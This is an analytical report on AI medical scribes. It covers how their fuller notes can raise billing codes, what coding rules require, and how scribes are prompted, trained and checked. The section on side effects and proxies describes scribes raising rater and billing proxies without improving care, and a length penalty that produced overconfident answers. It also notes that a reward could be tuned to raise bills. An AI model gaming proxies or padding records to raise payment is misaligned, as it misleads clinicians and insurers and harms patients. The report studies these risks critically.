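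Independent doctors rated the AI system's notes higher than the clinicians' for completeness, accuracy and readability, even though the AI system's notes were considerably longer. There was no separate scale for concision, so a doctor who found a note too long could only mark it down for readability.

The supervising doctors, who had to work with the notes, took slightly longer to review the AI system's notes than the clinicians' and shortened them more often. Yet their edits did not clearly improve the ratings for readability or accuracy.

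Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between length and ratings, which suggests that the raters didn't simply like long notes. With only 60 scenarios, though, the study could have missed a modest effect of length, and the researchers don't rule one out on ratings of completeness. The system may have written more because it had found out more. It asked about 64 percent of the warning signs on a checklist, compared with 40 and 52 percent for the two groups of clinicians.

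Clinicians may have learned to be brief because writing takes them time, while an extra paragraph takes the software almost none. This is probably an underrated reason for fuller notes. The time needed to type used to roughly limit what went into a note, and a scribe removes that limit even if its training doesn't favor longer notes.

### Templates and prompts

A scribe usually fills in a template that somebody designed, whereas a general chatbot chooses its own layout. If the template has one section per problem, the scribe still has to determine which conditions in the conversation are problems that need a section. It would have less reason to include the diabetes if the template specified "conditions managed today" rather than "all conditions discussed".

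Empty headings may also lead scribes to add text. Some prompts in Borisov and colleagues' test contained almost nothing, such as a row of dots or the word "help". The right response was a short request for clarification, but several models wrote at length. Something similar could explain why two commercial scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, though nobody has checked whether removing the examination heading would stop this.

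Clinicians don't always control these settings. In an English pilot that Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, doctors kept wanting to adjust the instructions that determined what their documents included. The health service organization wouldn't let them until it had approved the changes. There are sensible safety reasons for that, but a doctor who finds the notes too full may have to delete the same kind of entry every day.

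Features that suggest codes are tied more directly to payment. Suki's offer to add a urinary tract infection to the visit's diagnoses comes after the conversation, when the doctor can still compare it with what happened. *DeepScribe's How AI Is Changing Coding in Healthcare*, an undated page on the company's blog, describes "HCC nudges" that remind clinicians before and during the visit of conditions they need to record again. The product also adds diagnosis codes to the note automatically and recommends a visit level.

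A reminder before a visit can change what happens during it. Suppose the doctor sees on the screen that nobody has recorded the patient's diabetes this year. The doctor asks how her blood sugar has been, she says it has been fine, and the scribe writes this up accurately. The transcript now fully supports an entry that can bring a Medicare Advantage plan $2,254. The question may also have been worth asking, since people with diabetes need regular follow-up. Comparing the note with the recording can't show whether the doctor would have asked without the reminder.

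The results from FMOL Health and McLeod Health don't separate the effect of these features from that of the written draft, so how much the features add to notes is still unknown.

### What buyers ask for and vendors promise

Mac Boyter of KLAS told Trang about a hospital executive who wants "coding uplift" from her scribe, meaning higher payment for visits, and also wants it to order follow-up tests and enter prescriptions. Technology and finance executives tell him much the same: clinicians love the tools, but "I need to see the money."

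This is one analyst's account of private conversations, and some of those executives would be satisfied with savings or smoother work. But the vendors' advertising fits the account well. Suki says its tools can increase revenue by $1,688 per user per month. That is about ten times the $167 that Rotenstein and colleagues estimated at five academic medical centers, and several times the price of a typical subscription. FMOL put the revenue from its increase in level 4 visits at $862 per clinician per month. At Medicare's office prices, about 21 visits a month would have to move from level 3 to level 4 to bring in that much, so some of the money may have come from extra visits or from insurers that pay more than Medicare. FMOL's clinicians saw 22 percent more patients after they started using Suki, according to a KLAS study that Trang cites.

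DeepScribe tells doctors that they probably left "revenue on the table" this week, and invites them to "maximize revenue". It presents this as accuracy, citing a coders' association's estimate that practices undercode 19 percent of visits. Selling doctors a way to recover money for work they did is legitimate. But if accuracy were the only aim, one would expect its page to mention bills that are too high as well as undercoding and lost revenue, and it doesn't.

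The demand for thorough notes can also come from doctors' own habits. The supervising doctors in Google's study sometimes edited notes to make them clearer for billing, even though the patients were actors and there was no bill. American doctors have spent years writing for billing coders. A scribe trained on their notes could pick up the habit without any instruction about money, and it would then be hard to tell whether the extra detail came from the model or from market pressure on doctors.

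### A test across countries

Comparing countries could help separate these explanations. England and Spain don't use the American visit levels, so an extra entry in the plan doesn't raise the fee in the same way. If scribes write equally full notes there, the model's default behavior probably explains more. If they write fuller notes only where extra text raises the fee, product design and buyers' wishes explain more.

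The best evidence from England comes from a pilot that Cresswell and colleagues studied in 2025. They interviewed 45 people at general practices, hospitals and vendors in the Midlands and watched 16 hours of consultations. Many clinicians spent substantial time removing irrelevant detail from the drafts and adding what the scribe had missed, such as drug doses. One general practitioner said it took five minutes to read the record of a previous consultation, when their own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds. Another said that experienced colleagues may write little more than that the patient is fine.

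So scribes can produce notes that doctors find too full even without American billing. This supports the default explanation only weakly, because the study doesn't include note lengths, and the same draft would look longer to an English GP who writes two lines than to an American doctor who writes two pages. English doctors also have their own reasons to want more text. Some liked the extra detail because it might protect them in a legal dispute. Practice staff wanted the notes to include the right terms for the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which rewards general practices for good care, so payment there still depends on the record, though less directly than in America.

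*Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) has far more data but offers less evidence on whether anyone asked for the thoroughness. It covers a scribe that the hospital network Quirónsalud built for itself. Clinicians used it in 2.3 million of 11.6 million outpatient visits between September 2024 and December 2025. The software uses predefined templates to fill in a structured form, which the doctor corrects. The drafts and final versions were 87 to 89 percent similar in meaning, according to a computer measure of the text.

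High similarity between the drafts and the final notes shows that doctors changed little, but not that the drafts contained only what was needed. If a draft included an unnecessary diagnosis and the doctor left it in, the two versions would match perfectly. The published results don't include the length of the notes or the number of diagnoses, so they can't show whether the drafts were excessive. Quirónsalud is well placed to check because it has the texts. It also built the scribe itself, so no outside vendor had to persuade it with promises of revenue.

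Even good measurements from each country could be misleading, because a company may design its templates for American hospitals and then sell the same product abroad. English notes would then be detailed because of American billing. A cleaner test would run the same recordings through one product twice, once with its American settings and once with its English ones, and count the statements and plan entries in the notes. The model and the conversation would be identical, so any consistent difference would have to come from the settings. A third run with only the instruction to write a note of the visit would show what the model does by default.

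### Side effects and proxies

AI safety researchers use the term "side effect" for a change that a system causes while doing its task, and that nobody wanted or thought to rule out. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase standing in its shortest path across the room. The extra $40.42 is a side effect in this sense if the scribe adds the diabetes entry only because it tends to be thorough, but not if the hospital bought the scribe to raise its bills.

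A system trained to maximize a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want may learn to raise the proxy without delivering what they want. For an AI scribe, the goal is a useful note, and the proxy is a rater's preference or a completeness score. Payment rules add a second proxy, because insurers can't observe a doctor's work and pay based on the description of it. A scribe that writes down everything can score well on both without any change in the patient's care.

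Correcting one proxy can make another problem worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues added a length penalty while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Fein and colleagues found a related bias in all five of their reward models, which scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged.

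Neither experiment involved clinical notes, but shortening those notes could carry the same risk. "Possible" is an easy word to cut, and without it a suspected heart failure can count as a confirmed one. A company that judged its correction by length alone would miss this error and think the correction had worked.

Some developers of general models have published relevant rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, lists staying within the scope of what one was asked to do among the standards of good professional work. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, asks its models to act within an agreed scope and control side effects. These rules weigh against a model adding diagnoses on its own initiative. They help much less when the scribe company tells the model to list every condition discussed, because listing the diabetes is then part of the task.

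### Who is responsible for the extra entry

If the entry comes from the model's default behavior, nobody chose the higher bill, and it would be unfair to accuse the hospital or the scribe company of upcoding on that evidence alone. The scribe company is still best placed to notice that its notes are fuller than doctors want, because it sees drafts from thousands of visits, while each doctor sees only a few a day. Once it knows, leaving the notes that way is a decision. The developer of the underlying model is less responsible, since it can't know how an American billing coder will read a sentence about metformin.

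Somebody did choose the templates and prompts. A company that prompts doctors to add diagnoses but never to remove them has decided which mistakes its product will correct. A hospital that turns the feature on shares responsibility for that decision, and bears more of it if it doesn't let doctors change the settings.

An executive who asks for coding uplift wants higher payment, and may well believe that her doctors have earned it. If so, she should be willing to have someone check. If the scribe also produces unearned increases, she can't fairly call them an accident of the software, because she asked for higher bills without asking how the product would distinguish earned increases from unearned ones.

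The doctor who signs the note remains legally responsible for the bill, but is the person least likely to have asked for the entry and has perhaps a minute to notice it.

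## What a record should contain

Hospitals think the longer note for the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes justified the extra $40.42, insurers think the money bought no care, and others blame the price list. A fourth view is that the proper scope of a medical record depends on the visit and the patient's care, and that a scribe should keep to that scope whatever the insurer pays.

A note has faithful scope if it contains the information established during the visit that the patient's care requires, and if the payment or scores it will produce have not influenced its content. A note fails this definition if it leaves out a patient's chest pain or adds a diagnosis to increase payment. The definition is hard to apply because almost any detail might one day be useful to someone's care.

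### What coding and payment rules already require

For office visits, coders follow CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). They code documented conditions that exist at the time of the visit and "require or affect patient care, treatment or management". They leave out previously treated conditions that no longer exist.

This test is looser than the one for visit levels, which counts only problems the doctor addressed. Suppose a doctor treating a diabetic patient's rash avoids steroid tablets because they would raise the patient's blood sugar. The diabetes affected the treatment, so it belongs on the claim, even if the doctor did nothing about it. In the running example, the patient takes metformin and her doctor told her to continue, so most coders would probably accept diabetes as a diagnosis, but that alone doesn't make it a second problem that justifies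 a 99214.

The guidelines also distinguish facts about a patient from problems. For example, a coder can report living alone as a problem only if the note documents a risk or an unmet need for help at home.

For visit levels, CMS calls medical necessity "the overarching criterion for payment" and tells doctors that the volume of documentation should not be the main influence on the level. *E/M Coding*, from the Medicare claims contractor CGS Medicare, describes a tendency to "over document" and then bill too high, and warns that information not pertinent to the patient's situation at the time doesn't count. CGS Medicare (2024) separately tells doctors not to add anything to the record "for the sole purpose of meeting a specific CPT® code".

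These rules support the fourth view, but most of them apply only after the note is written. A coder sorting documented conditions can't tell that the assessment in the diabetes entry never took place. The CGS rule about purpose does cover how the note is written, but an auditor can't determine purpose from the note, and in the diabetes example nobody had that purpose.

### Note bloat

Well before AI scribes, clinicians complained about "note bloat," unnecessary text that makes notes too long and buries what matters. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) cites an estimate that in 2020 clinicians copied half of a typical note from earlier notes, up from a third in 2015. With that much duplication, a doctor who sees 10 patients a day might have to review at least 85 pages, spread over nearly 700 notes.

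A scribe could reduce this kind of bloat because it drafts the note from today's conversation, so doctors have less need to copy last year's note. But it can also include passing remarks that no doctor would have bothered to type.

Shorter notes can be better. In one experiment that Frayha describes, medical students had a lesson in note writing and then used a short template that imported little data automatically. Their notes were 35 percent shorter than a control group's, and more accurate, up to date, organized and comprehensible. The lesson may have helped as much as the template.

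The American Medical Association advises health systems to remove the template links that automatically pull data into notes. In 2022, the American Medical Informatics Association started a campaign to cut the documentation burden by 75% within five years.

Their advice on AI-drafted notes is more general. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) says that the use of AI must be grounded in clinical integrity and professionalism, and names rationality, self-governance and competence as guideposts. AMIA's *Best Practices for Ambient Listening* acknowledges that best practices are still developing. Few doctors would object to this, but it doesn't help them decide whether to include the diabetes in the plan.

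In its booklet for clinicians, *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), CMS asks for documentation that is "clear and concise" and a record that is "complete", and these two aims can conflict.

### What readers say about AI notes

Many doctors who have to read their colleagues' AI notes dislike them. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analyzed 484 comments from eight Reddit forums for clinicians and other health workers. One commenter was excited about getting a scribe until they read their partners' notes. Another complained about a note with two separate histories of the same illness, which they said wasted five minutes of the reader's time.

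One commenter described using a scribe during a visit with a child who had a metabolic disease. The scribe listed every manifestation of the disease as a separate problem with its own plan, but recorded nothing of a half-hour discussion about the disease and its likely course. The extra problems might have helped to justify a higher bill, but the next doctor and the child's parents would have wanted a record of the discussion.

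Other commenters were happier. One said that AI scribes had improved their notes and probably made them a better doctor. Another found the notes cleaner and more complete, and saw "a real difference" in HCC coding. A commenter who sees 30 patients a day called the notes "almost a little too good", which Atiku and Olakotan interpret as unease about over-documentation. They add that the comments don't demonstrate any upcoding.

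Reddit users aren't a representative sample of clinicians, and the researchers searched partly for words related to hallucination and proofreading, which probably turned up more complaints. But a blinded comparison also found problems with AI notes. In that study, 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardized primary care visits, according to Respiratory Therapy. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

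Some family physicians blame templates designed for billing for taking some of the human touch out of primary care, and think AI can help restore it (Underhill, Bracamonte and Pullins, *Reclaiming the Clinical Story*, 2026). That seems more likely if a scribe is instructed to record the patient's story than if it is instructed to write one heading per billable problem.

Much less is known about patients. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real use and found none that systematically compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story. The 20 patients interviewed at UW Health liked their notes, but a patient with an accent in the Reddit study reported that the AI misinterpreted half of what they said. This patient had been in the hospital with disseminated zoster, a widespread form of shingles, but the AI wrote at length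 about HIV and how they might have caught it. The patient said nobody corrected the note.

Patients can catch errors like this because they were in the room. They know whether the doctor listened to their heart, though not what the doctor was thinking. They may also want a note changed for their own reasons. One commenter described a woman who wanted her doctor to change "drinks 3 beers per day" to "drinks socially".

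### Three standards and four cases

"Faithful" could mean faithful to the conversation, to the clinician's judgment or to the needs of the next reader, who may be another doctor, the same doctor a year later or the patient. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, 2026) lists four aims for a note: to remind the doctor who wrote it, inform colleagues, meet legal and billing requirements, and educate the patient. All but the third concern people who will use the note for care.

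The table applies each standard to four cases.

| Case | The conversation | The clinician's judgment | The next reader's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient says her diabetes is fine, and the doctor says "Good, keep taking the metformin" | Record the home readings and the advice | Put it in the plan only if the doctor weighed the readings | One line with the readings and the drug |
| Last week's blood test shows slightly low sodium, and nobody mentions it | Leave it out | Depends on whether the doctor saw it and dismissed it | Say whether anyone has dealt with it |
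| The draft says "heart sounds normal", but the doctor never listened | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| The doctor says "You really should quit smoking" and moves on | "Advised to quit" | Brief advice, not a counseling session | The advice, and the patient's response if there was one |

All three standards allow the note to mention the diabetes, but they differ on where it should go, and the bill depends on the placement. The recording doesn't show which placement is right. The next reader mainly needs to know that the readings were normal on metformin, and can learn that equally well from the history or the plan.

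The sodium result is the hardest case. A scribe that works only from the conversation would miss it, which is bad if nobody has looked at the result. But a scribe that writes "hyponatremia, monitor" has recorded a judgment the doctor didn't make. A better scribe could ask the doctor about the sodium and leave the note alone until she answers. The CDC guidelines let hospital coders do something similar. Coders can't report an abnormal result on their own, but if the clinician has ordered further tests or treatment because of it, they may ask whether to add it. The scribe should choose its questions by the risk to the patient, not by whether a result would raise a payment.

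The heart examination is an easy case, at least in principle. Chen writes that "activity that did not occur should not be carried over in a note", and a false normal finding could mislead a doctor who hears a murmur next year and thinks it is new. AI didn't create this problem, as Frayha notes that templated examinations might not reflect what the doctor did either. The conversation standard has a weakness here, because a doctor who listens to the heart in silence has made a real finding that the recording lacks. She has to say it aloud or add it to the note herself.

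The note about the smoking advice should assert no more than what was said. "Advised to quit" is accurate, but "provided smoking cessation counseling" would suggest a conversation about methods, medication and the patient's readiness. If a quality measure gives full credit for one sentence of advice, the measure is too generous, but the note is still true.

None of the standards works alone, but they can do different jobs. For each item, the scribe or the doctor can ask:

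1. Did it happen? The conversation, the examination and the patient's record set the limits on what the note can state.
2. What did the clinician conclude? This determines the heading and how certain the wording is.
3. Would the next reader miss it? If not, it can go.

Only the doctor can answer the second question for the diabetes. A scribe that can't ask her could put the readings in the history and let her move them to the plan. If she did assess the diabetes, the practice may lose $40.42, but the next doctor still has the readings. If the scribe puts the diabetes in the plan instead, the record may contain an assessment that nobody made.

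### The same note for every payer

A reviewer can partly test whether a note's scope is faithful without knowing what the doctor thought, because the note for a given visit should be the same regardless of who pays or which score is calculated from it.

A scribe's note should not depend on the patient's insurance or on current fees. Suppose the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, which could gain $2,254 a year from the diabetes diagnosis. If an auditor gives the scribe the same recording but changes her coverage to traditional Medicare, and then to an employer's plan, the diabetes should appear under the same heading and with the same certainty each time. Likewise, a visit on December 31, 2026 should produce the same note as an identical visit the next day, when Medicare's fees change. The wording of AI drafts varies from one run to the next,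 so the auditor would have to compare many drafts to test this.

The condition applies only to the note. If an insurer won't cover a drug and the doctor prescribes another, the care itself has changed, and the note should reflect that. A letter asking an insurer to approve a scan can follow that insurer's rules, because it is a separate document. The length of the visit is a borderline case, since Medicare wants it in the record when the doctor bills by time, but a scribe could record it for every patient.

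A note with faithful scope has to show no consistent difference when the visit is the same and only the payer changes. Such a difference can't come from the patient's illness or the doctor's judgment, so it must come from the payment. This holds even if every sentence in both notes is true, because a scribe that picks the better-paid of two accurate notes for each insurer is still letting payment influence what it records.

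But a note can pass the payer test and still be bad. A scribe passes if it gives every condition the patient mentions its own entry in the plan, for every patient and every insurer. It also passes if it adds an invented heart examination to every note, or if it always produces a blank page. This matters because the most likely cause of unrequested billing increases is a scribe that writes full notes by default and has no information about the payer. That scribe would pass the payer test, so an auditor also needs the three questions above.

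Human doctors probably don't meet the condition either. A Canadian in the Reddit study writes only a sentence or two for simple patients, because they don't need "essays just to meet billing requirements". *Tech shows it can pave cow paths with the best of them*, in Health Data Management, quotes a passage saying that American doctors' notes are four times as long as those in other countries. This is weaker evidence than notes on the same visit with a different payer would be, because patients, laws and habits also differ between countries.

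One Reddit commenter suggested splitting the note into an AI-written section for billing and a separate section that doctors write for other doctors. This would spare the next doctor some reading, but insurers would then base payment on text that no treating clinician has a reason to read, so nobody who knows the patient would be likely to notice a false diagnosis in it.

### What keeping to the scope could cost

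A shorter note could make an illness easier to miss. If diabetes appears only in the history, a covering doctor who skims the plan might overlook it and prescribe steroids. Patient care is a good reason to make the diabetes more prominent, and it should apply equally to conditions that add nothing to a risk score, such as high blood pressure.

A faithful record should also include details that matter to the patient's care, even if they make the note longer. Frayha regrets that details such as a patient's grief get lost among the templates. If a woman stopped taking her pills after her husband died, the note should mention his death, even though no insurer will pay more for it.

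Doctors also write to protect themselves in court. Health Data Management reports that charting by exception, which leaves normal findings out of the record, often raised legal concerns. Those concerns are reasonable. If a patient with a headache later has a stroke, her doctor will want the note to show that he checked for weakness and found none. The next doctor would want that finding too, so it passes the test. A record of an examination that never took place protects the doctor much less, especially if a recording of the visit survives. Some text, such as a standard paragraph of warnings, protects only the doctor, and under the fourth view doctors would have to give up that protection. A hospital could keep the transcript as legal evidence instead, but that would create new privacy risks, and a patient's lawyer could use it too.

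The risk of underpayment is better documented. Medicare made an estimated $3.9 billion in improper payments for evaluation and management services in its 2024 reporting period, according to CMS's *Evaluation & Management Services*. Incorrect coding accounted for 49 percent of that, and insufficient or missing documentation for 47 percent, or about $1.8 billion. Presumably some doctors did the work but wrote too little about it. At an audit, Medicare relies largely on its reviewers' judgment and will deny or downcode services that exceed the patient's "documented needs", according to CGS Medicare's *Medical Necessity for Evaluation and Management Services*. ICD10monitor's *Warning* reports that private insurers also cite Medicare's sentence on medical necessity when they downcode visits.

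For complex patients, a note that covers the visit faithfully often has to be longer. Suppose a man has heart failure and failing kidneys, and his doctor hesitates to raise his diuretic dose because it could help his breathing but harm his kidneys. The next doctor needs that reasoning, and it also supports billing a high visit level. Keeping to this standard is more likely to reduce the doctor's payment when the work leaves little to record, such as half an hour spent comforting a frightened patient, but the doctor can bill that visit by time.

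The last objection, that a scribe instructed to avoid higher codes would also be biased, is correct. Such a scribe would fail the payer test. If the doctor considered the glucose readings, leaving diabetes out of the plan to keep a 99213 from becoming a 99214 is as wrong as adding it to get the higher code. An insurer that supplied its own scribe would have mixed motives, since a Medicare Advantage plan gains from low visit levels but also from long lists of diagnoses. A scribe with faithful scope would ignore both incentives.

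The suggestion to put doubtful items in the history is defensible only if the scribe does the same when the plan entry would lower a bill or worsen a rating. A scribe that moved doubtful diagnoses to the history but left doubtful complications out of the note would protect the hospital's score.

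## Training a scribe to keep to the proper scope

A company that wants its scribe to record only information established during the visit and needed for the patient's care can set that limit at several stages. Most scribes start from a general language model. The scribe company writes instructions and a template for the model, and may add a few example notes. It can also train the model further to imitate finished notes, to favor one kind of note over another, or to earn a high score. It can then check each draft before the doctor sees it.

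Most published work on these methods is about reducing fabrications and omissions. Much less of it covers true statements that the record doesn't need, though a single one can be enough to raise a visit's billing code from 99213 to 99214.

### Instructions and example notes

The easiest first step is to give the model clear instructions. *AegisVox* (2026), a paper on privacy in long speech recordings, includes a strict set of instructions for writing clinical notes. The model must not infer missing diagnoses, examinations or tests, and it must preserve negation and uncertainty. When speakers correct themselves, it must record the final version. That rule is meant to prevent mistakes like the one made by two commercial scribes, which recorded a thumb splint after the clinician had switched to a wrist brace.

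Other prompts make the model sort the facts before it writes. Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, have it split the conversation into single facts, attach a short excerpt of the transcript to each, and give each one of six labels:

1. It affects the diagnosis.
2. It affects the treatment.
3. Record-keeping standards require it whatever the complaint, as with allergies and other illnesses.
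4. It will be useful at a follow-up visit.
5. It may be useful some day.
6. It is irrelevant.

They tested this on 44 real visits to a Thai clinic. With an ordinary prompt, the transcript supported 92.5 percent of the statements in GPT-5.4's notes, and the notes contained 64.3 percent of the facts in the top three groups. With the sorting step, those figures rose to 98.3 and 74.6 percent. But the researchers didn't report how many irrelevant facts stayed in the notes. The labels would also put the patient's diabetes in the third group, as another illness, so the note should mention it, but they wouldn't determine whether it goes in the history or the plan.

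Showing the model examples of good notes is often easier than describing what a good note looks like. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) used example notes to produce 32 notes from recorded consultations. Three AI judges preferred the scribe's notes to notes by experts in 84 to 100 percent of comparisons, but no human judged that comparison.

Examples from the wrong setting can make a scribe perform worse. Hossain and colleagues tried a prompt with two complete primary care examples on their 45 rehabilitation sessions. One model refused to write 28 of the notes, on the grounds that the transcript wasn't a valid clinical encounter. After the researchers forbade refusals, its drafts captured about 27 percent of the therapists' statements, compared with 39 percent under a prompt without examples. The two prompts also differed in other ways,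 so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

### Training on notes and on preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce finished notes, so it learns their scope as well as their style. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a system that its developers first fine-tuned on reference notes and then trained further with a score for medical concepts.

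Preference training uses pairs of texts, one marked as better. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) applies it to nursing notes in critical care. What the model learns depends on how someone chose the better text in each pair.

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a formula to choose pairs of summaries. Their model wrote eight summaries of the same part of a hospital stay, and a second model checked each statement against the patient's record. A summary gained 1 point for each statement the record supported, and lost 3 for each one it contradicted and 0.5 for each one it didn't address. Each of the first 12 statements also added 0.25, and repetition and boilerplate lost points. The two summaries in a pair could differ by at most six statements, which made it harder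 for one to score higher just by containing fewer.

Training on these pairs cut the share of contradicted statements from 10.7 to 1.9 percent as measured by the checker used to pick the pairs, and from 11.6 to 6.4 percent as measured by GPT-4o. When the researchers removed the controls on coverage and repetition, the summaries contained fewer supported statements and about five times as much repetition.

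The main version's summaries were also 16 percent longer than the original model's, probably because the formula rewards any supported statement, whether or not the next doctor needs it.

### Training with a scored reward

Reinforcement learning can train a scribe directly on a score for how well its notes match the conversation. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model write three notes for each conversation. GPT-4o listed the facts in the conversation and compared them with each note. Each note's reward combined the share of its statements that the conversation supported with the share of the conversation's facts that it contained. Training then made the model more likely to write notes like those that scored above the average of the three.

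Support rose from 84 to 90 percent and completeness from 65 to 69 percent. All listed facts counted equally, so a patient's holiday plans, if GPT-4o listed them, counted as much as an allergy. The researchers, who work at Oracle Health, add that the reward could incorporate "billing preferences". A company could therefore use the same method to train a scribe to raise bills.

Kalavantavanich and colleagues built their six labels into a reward, and a small model trained with it produced more complete notes than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reward checks whether the model labels each fact correctly. But its completeness score appears to count facts under all six labels, so a model could correctly label a fact irrelevant and still be rewarded for putting it in the note.

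### A reward for proper scope

A reward for scope has to treat true but unnecessary statements as a cost. One simple version is:

score = R − 0.5 × I − 3 × U − (0.5 × minor omissions + 2 × serious omissions + 8 × critical omissions)

R is the number of statements that are supported and relevant to the patient's care, I is the number supported but irrelevant, and U is the number unsupported. This proposed formula is similar to that of Liu and colleagues, but theirs has no term for relevance and doesn't grade omissions by severity.

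Suppose the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes also mentions that she has nearly fainted twice since her last dose increase, and that the visit establishes ten facts her care requires. Three scribes write it up:

| Note | Relevant | Irrelevant | Unsupported | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 critical (the near-fainting), 3 minor |
| Padded | 10 | 12 | 2 | None |
| Well-scoped | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 minor |

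The ranking depends on the weights:

| Weights | Short | Padded | Well-scoped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the formula | −3.5 | −2 | **7.5** |
| Each irrelevant statement gains 1 point instead of losing 0.5 | −3.5 | **16** | 10.5 |
| Each irrelevant statement loses 3 points, and any omission loses 0.25 | **5** | −32 | 2.75 |

If every true statement earns a point, roughly as in the published rewards, the padded note scores highest. But if the company penalizes irrelevant statements as heavily as invented ones and ignores severity, the highest-scoring note leaves out the near-fainting.

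The severity penalties also affect whether a model should include a fact when it can't tell if the fact is relevant. Under the original weights, if omitting the fact would be a minor error, the model should include it when the chance that it's relevant is above 25 percent. If the omission would be critical, a chance of about 5 percent is enough. Some padding will remain, but mostly where leaving something out could hurt the patient.

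A company could start its severity grades from the rubric that Fox and colleagues wrote for AI judges. An omission is critical if it could plausibly change the diagnosis, treatment, urgency or follow-up, or if it removes a safety warning. The rubric also lists things a reviewer shouldn't penalize, such as leaving out small talk or recording a repeated fact only once. The grade should never depend on lost payment, because a scribe would then learn to treat omitting a billable diagnosis as seriously as omitting an allergy.

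A model could exploit the formula by splitting one fact into three statements to collect three points, so the scorer has to count each fact once. The scorer also has to treat the heading as part of the statement. "Home glucose readings normal" is supported wherever it appears, but putting it under its own diabetes heading in the plan also implies that the doctor assessed the diabetes. If she didn't, the entry should lose 3 points.

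### Why a plain length penalty drops safety facts

Subtracting a little from the score for every word would be much easier, but it would reward the model equally for deleting "nearly fainted twice since dose increase" and "is visiting her sister next month", because each has six words. Another part of the score would have to penalize the loss of the near-fainting, and AI judges detect omissions only slightly better than chance. The model would therefore be sure to gain from deleting a safety fact, often without a penalty. Negative findings such as "no chest pain" are especially at risk because they look like filler.

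Experiments outside note-writing show similar damage. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) trained small models to give shorter answers to clinical questions. In one case of a pregnant woman with painful bleeding, a light penalty on length cut the answer by 73 percent, and the model reached the right diagnosis. With a penalty four times as strong, accuracy fell to nearly zero across the test. A news summarizer in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), trained only to hit a target length, sometimes invented more content.

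*MDIA* (2026), which describes a system for answering medical questions, reports that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, at 0.47, while answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters scored 0.68. The developers say the shortest answers left out key clinical facts, though the questions behind those answers may also have been of different kinds.

Ignoring length is also risky. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise and detailed answers to the same cases. The detailed answers were about three to four times as long and scored higher, partly because a longer answer has more chances to meet the grading criteria. The researchers then adjusted the scores for length.

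Another option is to train the scribe toward a target length. The reward in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) falls as a summary's length gets further from the target. A summary that is half the target length, or one and a half times it, gets 61 percent of the full reward. This prevents very short notes, but a prescription renewal and a visit for heart failure with failing kidneys shouldn't have the same target.

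Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found a better compromise between brevity and quality. Their model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a quality score alone determines which ones are above average. Only those answers can earn a bonus for being short, and the bonus shrinks when the answers differ a lot in quality. On general writing and dialogue tasks, this method made answers about 30 percent shorter and kept 98 to 102 percent of the improvement from training, compared with 68 to 76 percent for two rival methods.

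For notes, this would work only if the quality score dropped when a note omitted the near-fainting. Otherwise the short note could be above average and get the bonus too. The scope formula above avoids some of the difficulty because it penalizes irrelevant statements rather than word count, so a complicated patient can still have a long note.

Whichever method a company uses, it should check the trained model's notes for side effects. Lamparth and colleagues, whose length penalty made a model overconfident, reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind. None provided enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed and not just replaced by another.

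### Checks on the finished draft

A check can improve a scribe without retraining it, but a check that looks only for missing facts will make notes longer. Hossain and colleagues' revision step added a lot of text, but it recovered only about one statement per note that matched what the therapist had written. Although the transcript supported three-quarters of the additions, the therapists had left most of them out of their own notes.

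*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that flags possible problems for the clinician without changing the draft. It marks sentences in the draft that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that seem important but are missing from the draft. On simulated visits, it found 89 percent of omissions while flagging about 15 of the 52 sentences in a typical transcript. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians caught 50 percent of omissions without the flags and 60 percent with them. Counting omissions caught by either the clinician or the software raised the total to 79 percent. Reviews with the flags took no longer.

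The tool doesn't flag statements that the source supports but that don't belong in the draft. Its model already rates how essential each sentence of the source is, so it could rate the draft's entries in a similar way and mark the least essential ones for deletion.

### Links to the recording

Several of these systems link each statement to its evidence. *AegisVox* requires an exact quotation from the transcript for every item in the note. A doctor who doubts a dose could check it in seconds if the clinic has kept the transcript or recording.

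But a link only proves that the transcript contains the words, so the diabetes entry would pass. A quotation can also match a transcript that is itself wrong. When Kalavantavanich and colleagues replaced human transcripts with automatic ones, every model's scores for support and completeness fell.

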